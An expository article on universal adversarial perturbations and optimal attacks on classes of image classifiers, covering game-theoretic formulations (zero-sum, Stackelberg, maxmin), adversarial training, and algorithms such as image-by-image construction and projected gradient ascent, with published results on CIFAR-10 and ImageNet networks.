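# Universal adversarial perturbations and optimal attacks on a class of classifiers

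## Classifiers, adversarial samples and two-player games

An adversarial attack on a classifier is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes the classifier mislabel it. In the best-known example, a network labels a photograph "panda", then labels it "gibbon" after an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts too small for the eye to notice. Most attacks tailor the change to one image and one network. A universal adversarial attack is a fixed attack that has to work in many cases. The phrase can mean a single pattern of pixel changes that fools a given classifier when added to almost any image. It can also mean a collection of altered images that is hard for every classifier of a certain kind to label correctly, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one is in use.

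Determining whether a best attack of either kind exists, and how to find it, involves both optimisation and game theory, because an attack's effectiveness depends on the classifier it is used against. Both require some definitions.

### Classifiers and losses

A classifier takes an input x and returns a score, or logit, for each of m possible labels. It predicts the label with the highest score. For a colour image, x is a list of intensities between 0 and 1, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels, so x has 3,072 numbers. Many networks also pass their scores through softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. The outputs are positive and add up to one, so people read them as probabilities. Softmax doesn't change the ranking of the labels.

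Each input x has a correct label y. Theorists assume that the pairs (x, y) come from a data distribution D that is not fully known. In practice, one has a finite sample of pairs and uses averages over the sample to estimate averages over D.

A loss function L(z, y) turns the scores z and the correct label y into a single number that is larger the worse the scores are. The crudest choice is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so that its average is the error rate. It jumps between its two values and gives an optimiser no slope to follow. Two continuous losses do most of the work in this field:

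- cross-entropy: ln(exp z₁ + … + exp zₘ) − z_y
- margin loss: (the highest score among the wrong labels) − z_y

Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the softmax probability of the correct label. The margin loss is easier to interpret because it is negative when the correct label has the highest score and positive when a wrong label does. In *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, Gao, Liu and Yu (2022) credit this loss to Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. Suppose a network gives a picture of a cat the scores 2 for cat, 1 for dog and −1 for ship. The margin loss is 1 − 2 = −1 and the cross-entropy is about 0.35. If an attacker changes the scores to 1.2, 1.5 and −1, the margin loss rises to 0.3 and the cross-entropy to about 0.90, and the network now labels the picture "dog".

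The function a network computes depends on its parameters θ, a long list of numbers that training adjusts to reduce the average loss. A fixed architecture (the number of layers, their widths and how they connect) defines a class of classifiers, with one member f_θ for each setting of the parameters. Gao and colleagues keep every parameter between −E and E for some fixed E. A class can also be a small set, such as three particular trained networks.

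### Adversarial samples

The attacker may change x only slightly, and the size of the change is measured by a norm. The maximum norm is the largest amount by which any single entry of x changes. The Euclidean norm is the length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the entries. The attack radius ε is the largest norm the attacker is allowed.

For CIFAR-10, the usual radius in the maximum norm is 8/255. Image files store each colour channel of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker can raise or lower each of the image's 3,072 values by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range, and can change them all at once. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) also uses a Euclidean radius of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and a maximum-norm radius of 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. For CIFAR-10, each limit allows changes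 that the other forbids. Moving every channel of an image by 8/255 gives a change of Euclidean length about 1.74, far above the Euclidean limit. A change of Euclidean length 0.5 can move one channel of one pixel by half its range, far more than the maximum norm limit allows.

These radii are conventions that Croce and colleagues took from earlier work, which had set them so that the true label should stay the same throughout the allowed region. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, concede that no such norm perfectly measures what people see as similar. A radius of 8/255 also looks too generous for a realistic attacker, because experiments in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) showed that simple detection programs pick out images attacked at that radius almost perfectly. These objections affect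 what a given number means in practice, but the mathematics works for any ε.

An adversarial sample for x is an input within the attack radius that the classifier mislabels. To find one, the attacker looks for the allowed input with the highest loss:

x_adv = the x′ that maximises L(f_θ(x′), y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Many papers treat this maximiser as the adversarial sample. This is safe with the margin loss, because if any allowed input puts a wrong label ahead, the input with the largest margin loss does too. With cross-entropy, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) showed in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that the maximiser can be correctly labelled even when another allowed input is mislabelled. Their example, with numbers filled in, has ten classes and two allowed inputs. The first input gives the correct label a probability of 0.11, one wrong label 0.09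 and the other eight 0.10 each. The second gives the correct label 0.49 and one wrong label 0.51. Only the second is mislabelled, but its cross-entropy is about 0.71, against 2.21 for the first, so an attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered adversarial samples for deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried on every network they studied. Many of the altered images also fooled separately trained networks, although among small digit-reading networks the error rate ranged from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of networks.

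How an attacker maximises the loss depends on what the attacker knows. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the full model, including its parameters, and can compute how the loss changes with each pixel. A black-box attacker can only send queries and read the answers. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, separate the case where the answers are scores from the harder one where they are only labels. Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, study a "no-box" setting, where the attacker cannot send queries at all but knows the class that the target belongs to, has data resembling its training data, and can train stand-in classifiers from the class. They point out that the choice of class can express how much the attacker knows. If the class contains only the target, the attacker knows the target exactly, and if it contains every network in some broad family,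 the attacker knows almost nothing about the target. In their survey of published attacks, Fenaux and Kerschbaum found that information about the training data or the training process can make up for most of an attacker's ignorance of the model.

### Adversarial training

The standard defence is to train the network on attacked images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as one formula:

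minimise over θ: E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

For each image, the inner maximum is the largest loss that an allowed change δ can cause. E averages these losses over the data distribution, and the outer minimum selects the parameters that make the average lowest. Ordinary training has the same form without the inner maximum.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. The method starts from a random point within the radius, computes the slope of the loss with respect to each entry of the image, and moves every entry a small step in the direction that raises the loss. It then pulls back any entry that has left the allowed range, and repeats. The network takes a training step on the resulting images. To test the search, the team restarted it from 100,000 random points around each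 of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, which is good evidence that methods of this kind will not find much higher ones, though the team acknowledged that isolated higher peaks may exist.

A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of inputs that it labels correctly under every allowed change. According to Croce and colleagues, computing it exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no efficient general method is known. An attack gives only an upper bound, because a stronger attack might have fooled the network on more images. For example, in the 2017 results of Mądry and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, 50.0% after a seven-step attack at radius 8/255, and 45.8% after a twenty-step attack at the same radius.

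Defences have improved a good deal since. The top entry on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack, has a robust accuracy of 73.71% at that radius and classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. The leaderboard excludes classifiers that use randomness. One of these, in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), reached a robust accuracy of 76.63% without adversarial training, but it was tested against a version of AutoAttack adapted to random classifiers, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust networks with ordinarily trained ones of the same or a similar architecture, and shows that adversarial training still substantially reduces accuracy on unaltered images.

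### Zero-sum games

The formula for adversarial training describes a two-player zero-sum game, in which each player chooses a strategy, the two choices together determine a payoff, and whatever one player gains the other loses. Here the payoff is the classifier's average loss on the altered inputs. The attacker tries to raise it, while the defender chooses a classifier to lower it. Papers often call the defender "the Classifier", meaning whoever trains it. This approach is older than the work on deep networks. Gao and colleagues trace it to Nilesh Dalvi and co-authors, who in 2004 modelled the contest between spammers and spam filters as a game.

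Matching pennies is about the smallest game that shows the difficulty. The attacker and the defender each put down a coin. If the coins show the same face, the attacker wins a penny from the defender; otherwise, the defender wins a penny from the attacker. The table gives the attacker's winnings.

| | Defender: heads | Defender: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker: heads** | +1 | −1 |
| **Attacker: tails** | −1 | +1 |

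In the classifier version of this game, the attacker chooses between two ways of altering an image instead of two sides of a coin, and the defender chooses between two networks, each fooled by only one of the alterations.

A pure strategy is a single fixed choice, such as heads. A best response is a player's optimal choice against a known strategy of the other player. Against heads, the attacker's best response is heads and the defender's is tails. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. Matching pennies has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, because in each of the four outcomes one player gains by switching. If both coins show heads, the defender switches to tails. The attacker then switches to tails, the defender to heads, and the attacker back to heads.

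A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. If the attacker shows heads with probability p, its average payoff is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 against a defender who shows heads and 1 − 2p against one who shows tails. One of these is negative unless p = 1/2, when both are zero. The same calculation applies to the defender. If each player tosses a fair coin, neither can gain by changing strategy, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium with payoff 0. In the version with networks, the attacker picks one of the two alterations at random and the defender picks one of the two networks at random. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. A class of neural networks has infinitely many members, so his theorem does not guarantee an equilibrium when the defender chooses from such a class.

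The maxmin is the highest payoff the attacker can guarantee when the defender replies as well as possible. The minmax is the lowest payoff to which the defender can hold the attacker when the attacker replies as well as possible. In matching pennies with pure strategies, the maxmin is −1 and the minmax is +1, because whoever shows a coin first loses the penny. The maxmin can never exceed the minmax, because for any attacker strategy a and defender strategy d with payoff φ(a, d), the lowest payoff a can yield is at most φ(a, d) and the highest payoff d can allow is at least φ(a, d). With mixed strategies, both values are 0 in matching pennies. Whenever the two values are equal, any pair of strategies that achieves them is a Nash equilibrium.

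In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds knowing what it is. A Stackelberg equilibrium consists of the leader's best commitment, given that the follower will play a best response, together with such a response. In matching pennies, a leader who must commit to heads or tails always loses, but one who may commit to a fair coin toss breaks even on average, because the follower knows the odds but not the outcome. Gao and colleagues formulate adversarial training as a Stackelberg game with the defender as leader, which is why the minimum is outside the maximum in its formula. An attack meant for a whole class of classifiers reverses this order.

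All of this reasoning assumes that both players care about the same payoff, which is not always true in practice. Robey and colleagues argue that the players should have different objectives. In their view, the defender should minimise cross-entropy, which with suitable scaling is never below the zero-one loss, so a low cross-entropy ensures a low error rate, while the attacker should maximise the margin, which finds a misclassified input whenever one exists. Their attack, built on that principle, matched AutoAttack on leading CIFAR-10 networks. However, the game is then no longer zero-sum, so the inequality between maxmin and minmax no longer compares the two players' guarantees on a common scale.

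## Deciding what the attack must cover and what counts as best

Before looking for the best universal attack, an attacker has to decide which cases it must cover and how to rank two attacks when each does better than the other in some cases. Papers differ on both decisions, and often use the same name for different choices.

### Universal across inputs and across classifiers

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, used the word "universal" for a single vector v that changes a network's prediction on most images. If k(x) is the label that the network predicts for an image x, then v has to meet two conditions:

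- ‖v‖ ≤ ε
- P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

P is the probability over images from the data distribution, and 1 − δ is the fooling rate the attacker wants, such as 0.8. The correct label y appears in neither condition. If the network mislabels an image and v corrects the mistake, that counts as a success, so a fooling rate is not an error rate.

Gao and colleagues use "universal" to mean that the attack covers a class of classifiers, and they give each image its own perturbation. The attacker alters N images so that the average loss is high even for the network in the class with the lowest average loss on the altered set. They call the result an optimal universal adversarial attack, although it contains no single vector to add to new images. Some papers combine the two senses. For example, *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) describes universal perturbations as misleading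 both multiple inputs and multiple models.

Considering inputs and classifiers separately gives four combinations. In the table, A is a rule that gives each input x its own change A(x), v is a single vector used for all inputs, and every change has norm at most ε. F is the class of classifiers, and E is the average over inputs and their labels.

| | One known classifier f | Every classifier in a class F |
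|---|---|---|
| **A separate change for each input** | maximise over A: E[ L(f(x + A(x)), y) ] | maximise over A: min over f in F of E[ L(f(x + A(x)), y) ] |
| **One change for all inputs** | maximise over v: E[ L(f(x + v), y) ] | maximise over v: min over f in F of E[ L(f(x + v), y) ] |

If the attacker knows the classifier and can change each input differently, the problem splits into one search per input, and each search produces an ordinary adversarial sample. The problem doesn't split this way for a class of classifiers, because the defender has to label all the inputs with the same network.

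Each added demand can lower the attacker's best payoff but never raise it. An attacker who may choose separate changes can make them all equal, so one shared vector never does better than the best separate changes. The minimum over a class is also never higher than the loss of any one member. A single vector against a whole class is therefore the hardest of the four to make effective. *Min-Max Optimization without Gradients* (2019) seeks one vector for several groups of images and several networks at once. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) does so for CLIP, a family of networks that match images with text. The resulting vector also works on new datasets and on systems that use CLIP for other tasks, such as writing captions.

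Averaging over inputs is also a choice. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues require a vector to succeed only on most images. In *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) instead look for the vector that does best on its hardest image. This is much stricter, because a single image that is hard to attack can determine which vector is best.

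### The no-box threat model

The usual reason to attack a whole class is that the attacker has no access to the target. In the no-box setting of Bose and colleagues, for example, the attacker knows the class F but cannot query the target. The attacker has the images to be altered and some reference data. These data need only resemble the target's training data, whereas earlier transfer attacks usually relied on a model trained on the same dataset as the target.

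White-box and black-box attackers both try to raise the loss of one particular network. A no-box attacker has no such network, so Bose and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the target is the member of F that has the lowest loss under the attack. This gives the upper right-hand formula in the table, except that they also let the attacker choose changes at random.

When an attacker learns something about the target, F shrinks, so the minimum over F either rises or stays the same. Fenaux and Kerschbaum order kinds of knowledge in a similar way. In their ordering, one piece of information dominates another if an attacker can efficiently work out the second from the first. The parameters dominate the exact architecture, which dominates a list of possible architectures, and F grows with each step down this order.

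If F contains every network of some architecture, the worst case is harsh because F includes networks trained on the altered images themselves. Real targets are normally trained on ordinary images, without any examples of the attack. An attack with a low guaranteed payoff can therefore still have a high success rate against the networks people actually use. Bose and colleagues use the reference data to steer their stand-in classifier towards networks that do well on ordinary images.

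### Two questions about existence

Gao and colleagues organise their theory around two questions: whether some classifier has optimal robustness against every attack, and whether optimal adversarial samples exist for a given class of classifiers and a given data distribution. "Optimal" means the best achievable, so the most robust network in a class may still mislabel half of the attacked images, and the best attack on a class may only rarely fool its strongest members. A best attack might not exist, since a series of better and better attacks need not end in one. For networks with a fixed architecture and bounded parameters, Gao and colleagues answer yes to both questions.

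*Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (Perdomo and Singer, 2019) calls the design of optimal attacks on a set of classifiers "a basic theoretical question in robust machine learning". There are good reasons to agree, although this may look like the less useful of the two questions because it seems to help only the attacker.

Research on adversarial samples has long repeated a cycle in which one team publishes a defence, another breaks it with a new attack, and a third trains a network against that attack. Fenaux and Kerschbaum attribute this to the lack of a reliable standard for evaluation. The best attack on a class of classifiers would provide a fixed standard, because it would stay the same however many new networks of that class people trained. But it would apply only to one class, one attack radius and one loss, so someone who invented a new architecture would have to find a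 new best attack.

An optimal attack would also set a limit on how robust networks in the class can be. Suppose an attack causes every network in the class to misclassify at least 30% of some set of images. Then no network in the class can have a robust accuracy above 70% on those images, however it is trained. Any attack with a guaranteed error rate gives such a limit, and the best attack gives the tightest limit possible from a single attack. A defender who reaches the limit can stop looking for better training methods and change the architecture.

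Finally, the guaranteed payoff is a lower bound on how well an attack transfers. Most evidence on transfer comes from building an attack on one network and trying it on a few others. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a vector built for VGG-19, an image classifier, changed 77.8% of that network's predictions and between 53.6% and 73.5% of the predictions of five other networks. They call such vectors "doubly universal". These figures describe only those five networks, and a sixth might be harder to fool. If the guaranteed payoff over a class is 50%, the attack transfers at a rate of at least 50% to every member, including networks that nobody has trained yet.

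### From spam filters to an order of moves

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described a "never-ending game" in which spammers add innocent words to their messages, filters are updated to detect the trick, and spammers find another. In their model, each change to a message has a cost, and the spammer leaves a message alone if disguising it would cost more than it brings in. They stated that a Nash equilibrium always exists when every change either costs one unit or is impossible, but left the general case open. They let each side make one move instead of solving for an equilibrium. The spammer plays the best attack on a filter that doesn't account for attacks, and the filter then plays its best reply.

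Later work questioned assumptions about what the players know and who moves first. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that attackers rarely know the classifier perfectly, and studied how an attacker could learn enough about one to defeat it. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, had the designer commit to a filter first and the spammer, who can test messages against it, respond. They also pointed out that no filter is optimal regardless of what the spammer does, because each player's losses depend on both moves. Likewise, "the best attack" has no definite meaning until we specify what the defender knows and when the defender moves.

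Brückner and Scheffer saw little point in letting the attacker move first, because a defender who sees the altered data in advance has only a simple fitting problem to solve. *Game Theoretical Adversarial Deep Learning with Variational Adversaries* (Chivukula, Yang and colleagues, 2021) nevertheless uses that order, with a neural network that retrains after each attack.

A no-box attacker can reason as the leader, the player who moves first, without revealing the attack to anyone. Such an attacker can't observe the target and wants an attack that would work even if the defender had prepared for it. Assuming that the defender responds to the attack lets the attacker calculate what the attack is guaranteed to achieve. The objection to this order of moves is fair if the order is meant to describe events, since a spammer doesn't publish next month's messages in advance.

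### Five meanings of "best"

As before, φ(a, f) is the payoff of attack a against classifier f. The literature uses at least five standards for the best attack.

| Best in the sense of | The attacker chooses |
|---|---|
| One classifier g | the a that maximises φ(a, g) |
| Each classifier at once | one a that maximises φ(a, f) for every f in F |
| The average | the a that maximises the weighted average of φ(a, f) over F |
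| The maxmin | the a that maximises the lowest φ(a, f) over F |
| Mixed strategies | the probability distribution over attacks whose average payoff has the highest minimum over F |

Being best against one classifier is the standard of ordinary white-box attacks. It says nothing about any other classifier.

An attacker would like one change that is best against every classifier at once, and for a small set this is sometimes possible. If some allowed change makes every classifier in the set mislabel an image, no attack can do better on that image under the zero-one loss. Perdomo and Singer found that such changes often existed in their experiments. With other losses it is much harder, because one change would have to maximize every classifier's loss. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023) treats fooling all the models in an ensemble as a problem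 with several objectives, one for each model. Such problems generally have no single best solution, only a range of compromises in which doing better on one model means doing worse on another.

Averaging the losses avoids the difficulty, but it requires weights, and an attacker who knows nothing about the target has no obvious way to choose them. An average can also hide poor performance against one classifier. Suppose one attack fools classifier A on 90% of images and classifier B on 10%, while a second attack fools each of them on 40%. With equal weights, the first attack wins by 50% to 40%. Under the maxmin standard, the second is better because its worst result is 40%, compared with 10% for the first. Perdomo and Singer warn that an attack on the average of several classifiers can be arbitrarily ineffective, since it may leave one of them with perfect accuracy.

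In practice, the worst-case and average standards overlap. Wang and colleagues give each model a weight and shift the weights towards the models that the attack fools least, with a penalty, scaled by γ, for departing from equal weights. When γ is zero, only the hardest model counts, and as γ grows, the method approaches plain averaging. On CIFAR-10 they report average improvements of between 9% and 35% over equal weighting, depending on the type of attack. Huang and colleagues maximise an average over stand-in networks, but their procedure leans towards the worst case because at each step it favours the networks that their vector has so far fooled least. Their largest experiment draws on 64 networks, 16 at a time.

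The attacker has more options if mixed strategies are allowed, meaning it can randomize over perturbations, and the maxmin standard still determines which option is best. Perdomo and Singer define an optimal attack on a finite set of classifiers this way, and a small example shows why they consider randomness necessary.

### Two classifiers and three values

Take one image that classifiers A and B both label correctly. The change v₁ makes A mislabel it but not B, v₂ makes B mislabel it but not A, and no other allowed change fools either of them. Under the zero-one loss, the payoffs are:

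| | Defender: A | Defender: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker: v₁** | 1 | 0 |
| **Attacker: v₂** | 0 | 1 |

If the attacker commits first to a single change, the defender picks the classifier that resists it and the payoff is 0. If the defender commits first, the attacker picks the change that works and the payoff is 1. In mixed strategies, each side chooses between its two options with equal probability, as in matching pennies, and the expected payoff is 1/2.

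The five standards give different answers in this game. The best attack on A is v₁ and the best on B is v₂, so no attack is best against both. With equal weights, v₁ and v₂ tie at 1/2. Every fixed choice guarantees exactly 0, so v₁, v₂ and leaving the image alone are all maxmin attacks. Only the coin toss guarantees the attacker more than 0 in expectation.

The example also shows that a maxmin attack may not end the cycle of attack and defence. One exists here, but the players still cycle forever if each replies to the other with a single choice. The cycle stops only when both choose by coin toss.

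The attacker can also hedge without randomness. Suppose there are two such images and the defender must use the same classifier for both. If the attacker applies v₁ to one image and v₂ to the other, either classifier gets one image wrong, which guarantees an error rate of 1/2. Perdomo and Singer analyse one image at a time and say that nothing is lost by doing so, which holds if the defender may choose a new classifier for each image. A defender who has to deploy one network is weaker, and an attacker with many images can exploit this by applying different changes to different images.

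The order of the three values in the example, 0 ≤ 1/2 ≤ 1, holds in every zero-sum game that has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. Gao and colleagues prove this for networks and a finite sample of images. To see why, at the equilibrium let p* be the defender's mixed strategy, q* the attacker's, and V the payoff.

Take any single attack a. The lowest payoff of a over the class is at most its average payoff when the defender draws f from p*, because a minimum never exceeds an average. That average is at most V, because q* is a best response to p* and a is one of the alternatives open to the attacker. So

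min over f of φ(a, f) ≤ V for every a,

and the maxmin, which is the largest of these minima, is at most V as well.

Now take any single classifier f. The highest payoff that any attack achieves against f is at least the average payoff when the attacker draws a from q*. That average is at least V, because p* is a best response to q* and the defender could have played f instead. So

max over a of φ(a, f) ≥ V for every f,

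and the minmax is at least V. Putting the two halves together:

maxmin in pure strategies ≤ V ≤ minmax in pure strategies

The gaps on either side of V need not be equal. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built one vector for each of six ImageNet networks and measured its fooling rate on all six. These rates can serve as the payoffs of a game in which the attacker chooses one of the six vectors and the defender chooses one of the six networks. An attacker who commits first should choose the vector built for VGG-16, which changes at least 55.8% of predictions on every network. A defender who commits first should choose VGG-19, on which no vector changes more than 77.8%. With mixed strategies, the value of the game is about 58.9%. Compared with committing to one choice, randomising therefore raises the fooling rate the attacker can guarantee by only about 3 percentage points, but lowers the defender's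 worst case by about 19.

### What the maxmin attack guarantees

Gao and colleagues describe their maxmin attack as "the best adversary" for any input and for all the networks in the class. Read literally, that is the second of the five standards, and the maxmin attack doesn't generally meet it. For any network g, an attack that maximises φ(a, g) does at least as well on g as the maxmin attack. The difference can be as large as the payoff allows. In the two-classifier example, v₁ is a maxmin attack with payoff 0 against B, while v₂ has payoff 1 against B. In the six-network game, the maxmin vector fools VGG-F on 63.4% of images, while the vector built for VGG-F fools it on 93.7%.

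The claim about inputs is too strong as well. The payoff is an average over N images, so the attack may fail on some of them if that improves the average. The attack also consists only of altered versions of those N images and provides no rule for altering others.

If a* is a maxmin attack with guaranteed payoff m, then every network in the class has an average loss of at least m on the images that a* alters, and no other single attack can guarantee more. Bose and colleagues likewise describe their result as a guarantee about the classifiers in the class that are hardest to fool. This guarantee is useful to an attacker who cannot identify the target, since one who can is better off using an attack built for it.

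## Finding one perturbation that works on many inputs

Suppose the attacker knows the classifier but has to add the same vector v to every image. Under the definition by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, v only has to reach a target fooling rate within the attack radius, so their algorithm stops at any vector that does. Most later methods instead try to maximize the average loss.

### Building the vector one image at a time

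The algorithm needs a set X of sample images and a target fooling rate. It starts with v = 0 and goes through X in some order:

1. Check whether the network gives x + v a different label from x. If it does, move on to the next image.
2. Otherwise, find the shortest extra push r that takes x + v across the decision boundary, the surface on which the network's preferred label changes.
3. Replace v with v + r.
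4. If v now exceeds the attack radius, replace it with the nearest vector inside. With the maximum norm, this means cutting every entry back to between −ε and ε.
5. After the last image, measure the fooling rate of v on X. Stop if it has reached the target, and otherwise go through X again.

The shortest push is hard to compute for a deep network, so the team approximated it with DeepFool, an earlier method that repeatedly treats the boundary as flat near the current point and steps to it. A push that fools the network on one image can undo the effect of v on earlier images, so the fooling rate may not rise from one pass to the next. The result also depends on the order of the images. Five different orders gave five nearly perpendicular vectors for GoogLeNet.

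The original experiments used 10,000 ImageNet training images, ten from each class, and tested each vector on 50,000 others. The radius was 10/255 in the maximum norm, two and a half times the radius RobustBench uses for ImageNet. Each row of the table gives one vector's fooling rates in per cent, and the diagonal entry is its rate on the network it was built for.

| Built for | ResNet-152 | VGG-19 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | CaffeNet | VGG-F |
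|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 84.0 | 45.5 | 47.0 | 50.5 | 46.3 | 46.3 |
| VGG-19 | 58.0 | 77.8 | 73.5 | 53.6 | 57.2 | 64.0 |
| VGG-16 | 63.4 | 73.1 | 78.3 | 56.5 | 55.8 | 63.4 |
| GoogLeNet | 45.5 | 39.8 | 39.2 | 78.9 | 43.8 | 46.2 |
| CaffeNet | 48.0 | 39.9 | 39.9 | 47.7 | 93.3 | 74.0 |
| VGG-F | 47.4 | 42.1 | 42.1 | 48.4 | 71.8 | 93.7 |

Transfer between networks is far from symmetric. The vector built for VGG-16 changes 56.5% of GoogLeNet's predictions, but GoogLeNet's vector changes only 39.2% of VGG-16's. With a Euclidean radius of 2,000 on the 0–255 pixel scale, about 4% of the average image's Euclidean norm, the vectors change between 82.0% and 90.3% of predictions on the networks they were built for.

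The vectors fooled the networks almost as often on new images as on the ones used to build them, with a gap of at most 2.4 percentage points. Even a vector built from 500 images, fewer than one per class, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images. All six networks date from 2012 to 2015 and have no defence against attacks, so the figures are now mostly of historical interest.

### Raising the average loss

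The other approach treats v as something to train, much as one trains a network's parameters:

maximise over ‖v‖ ≤ ε: (1/N) Σ L(f(xᵢ + v), yᵢ)

Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues (2018), in *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, solve this by projected gradient ascent. At each step they draw a random batch B of images and update

v ← Π( v + (α/|B|) Σ sign ∇L(f(xᵢ + v), yᵢ) )

where the gradient ∇ is taken with respect to v, α is the step size and Π cuts each entry back to the allowed range. This is the projected gradient descent of Mądry and colleagues with one vector shared by the whole batch. Because the sign comes inside the sum, each image contributes +1 or −1 to each pixel value, however steep its loss is.

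A high average loss does not guarantee a high fooling rate. If y is the correct label, replacing one wrong prediction with another raises the loss little, though the fooling rate counts it as a success. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using the network's own prediction for the unaltered image as y. Even then, a few images that v already fools can raise the average by acquiring very large losses. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by capping the margin loss, so that an image stops influencing v once a wrong label leads by a set amount.

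Gradient ascent is also simpler to run. The image-by-image algorithm needs a separate search for every image that v doesn't yet fool, and the searches have to run in sequence because each starts from the v that the last one produced. Gradient ascent needs one gradient per image per step and can compute a whole batch at once. Zhang, Xu and colleagues timed it at 28 minutes for VGG-16. Pérolat and colleagues nevertheless say it takes several orders of magnitude more computation than attacking a single image. The attacker only has to do this computation once, since adding v to further images takes almost none.

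### Four points on a line

A one-dimensional example shows what an attacker loses by using one shared vector for all inputs, and how each method can go wrong. Positive points lie at 0.5 and 1, and negative points lie at −0.5 and −1. The classifier predicts "positive" above 0 and "negative" below, and the attack radius is 0.6.

With a separate shift for each point, the attacker can move 0.5 to −0.1 and −0.5 to 0.1. The points at 1 and −1 are too far from the threshold to cross it, so the error rate is 2/4. A single shift v has to move all four points in the same direction. If v = −0.6, the point at 0.5 crosses the threshold, but both negative points move further from it. If v = 0.6, only the point at −0.5 crosses. No single shift fools more than one point, so the highest error rate the attacker can reach with one is 1/4.

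Now run the image-by-image algorithm on the points in the order 0.5, 1, −0.5, −1:

| Point visited | Position under the current v | Push needed | New v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1, cut back to −0.6 |
| −0.5 | −1.1 | +1.1 | 0.5 |
| −1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 1, cut back to 0.6 |

(Each push must go slightly further than shown so that the point crosses.) The pass ends at v = 0.6, which fools one point, the most any shift can fool. But every later pass swings to −0.6 and back, so the procedure never ends if the attacker sets a target above 25%.

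Gradient ascent can fail for a different reason: the average loss may have no slope where the search starts. If the classifier gives "positive" the score x and "negative" the score 0, the margin loss is −x for a positive point and x for a negative one. Adding v lowers the loss of both positive points by v and raises that of both negative points by v, so the average stays at −0.75 for every v, even though v = 0.6 raises the error rate from 0 to 1/4. With cross-entropy, the average loss rises from about 0.394 at v = 0 to 0.432 at v = ±0.6, but its slope at v = 0 is zero because the average is lowest there. The search therefore has to start away from v = 0, and the starting point determines which of the two points it fools.

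The same cancellation can happen in any number of dimensions. Choi and Farnia (2022) point out in *Universal Adversarial Directions* that for small Euclidean radii, the best v points along the average of the images' loss gradients, so gradients in opposite directions cancel. They instead fix only the line of movement and let the sign and size vary from image to image, which would fool two points again in this example.

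### The two methods on the same networks

Zhang, Xu and colleagues reran both methods at radius 10/255 and compared them with their own method, DM-UAP. The table shows each vector's percentage fooling rate on the network it was built for.

| Images | Method | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Image by image | 84.3 | 55.0 | 75.4 | 74.8 | 57.4 |
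| 10,000 | Gradient ascent | 96.3 | 86.1 | 92.8 | 92.9 | 90.3 |
| 10,000 | DM-UAP | 97.2 | 93.3 | 98.4 | 97.8 | 92.9 |
| 500 | Image by image | 48.7 | 15.9 | 26.7 | 26.1 | 18.0 |
| 500 | Gradient ascent | 89.2 | 55.4 | 73.1 | 65.5 | 18.9 |
| 500 | DM-UAP | 96.1 | 88.1 | 96.8 | 96.6 | 83.9 |

The older algorithm scored lower in the rerun than it had originally, when it reached fooling rates of 78.9% on GoogLeNet and 84.0% on ResNet-152. Gradient ascent also beats those original figures, but by a smaller margin. With only 500 images, its fooling rate on ResNet-152 drops sharply. This is a failure of the search, because DM-UAP found a vector with a fooling rate of 83.9% from the same number of images. A low fooling rate from one method is therefore weak evidence that a network resists universal perturbations.

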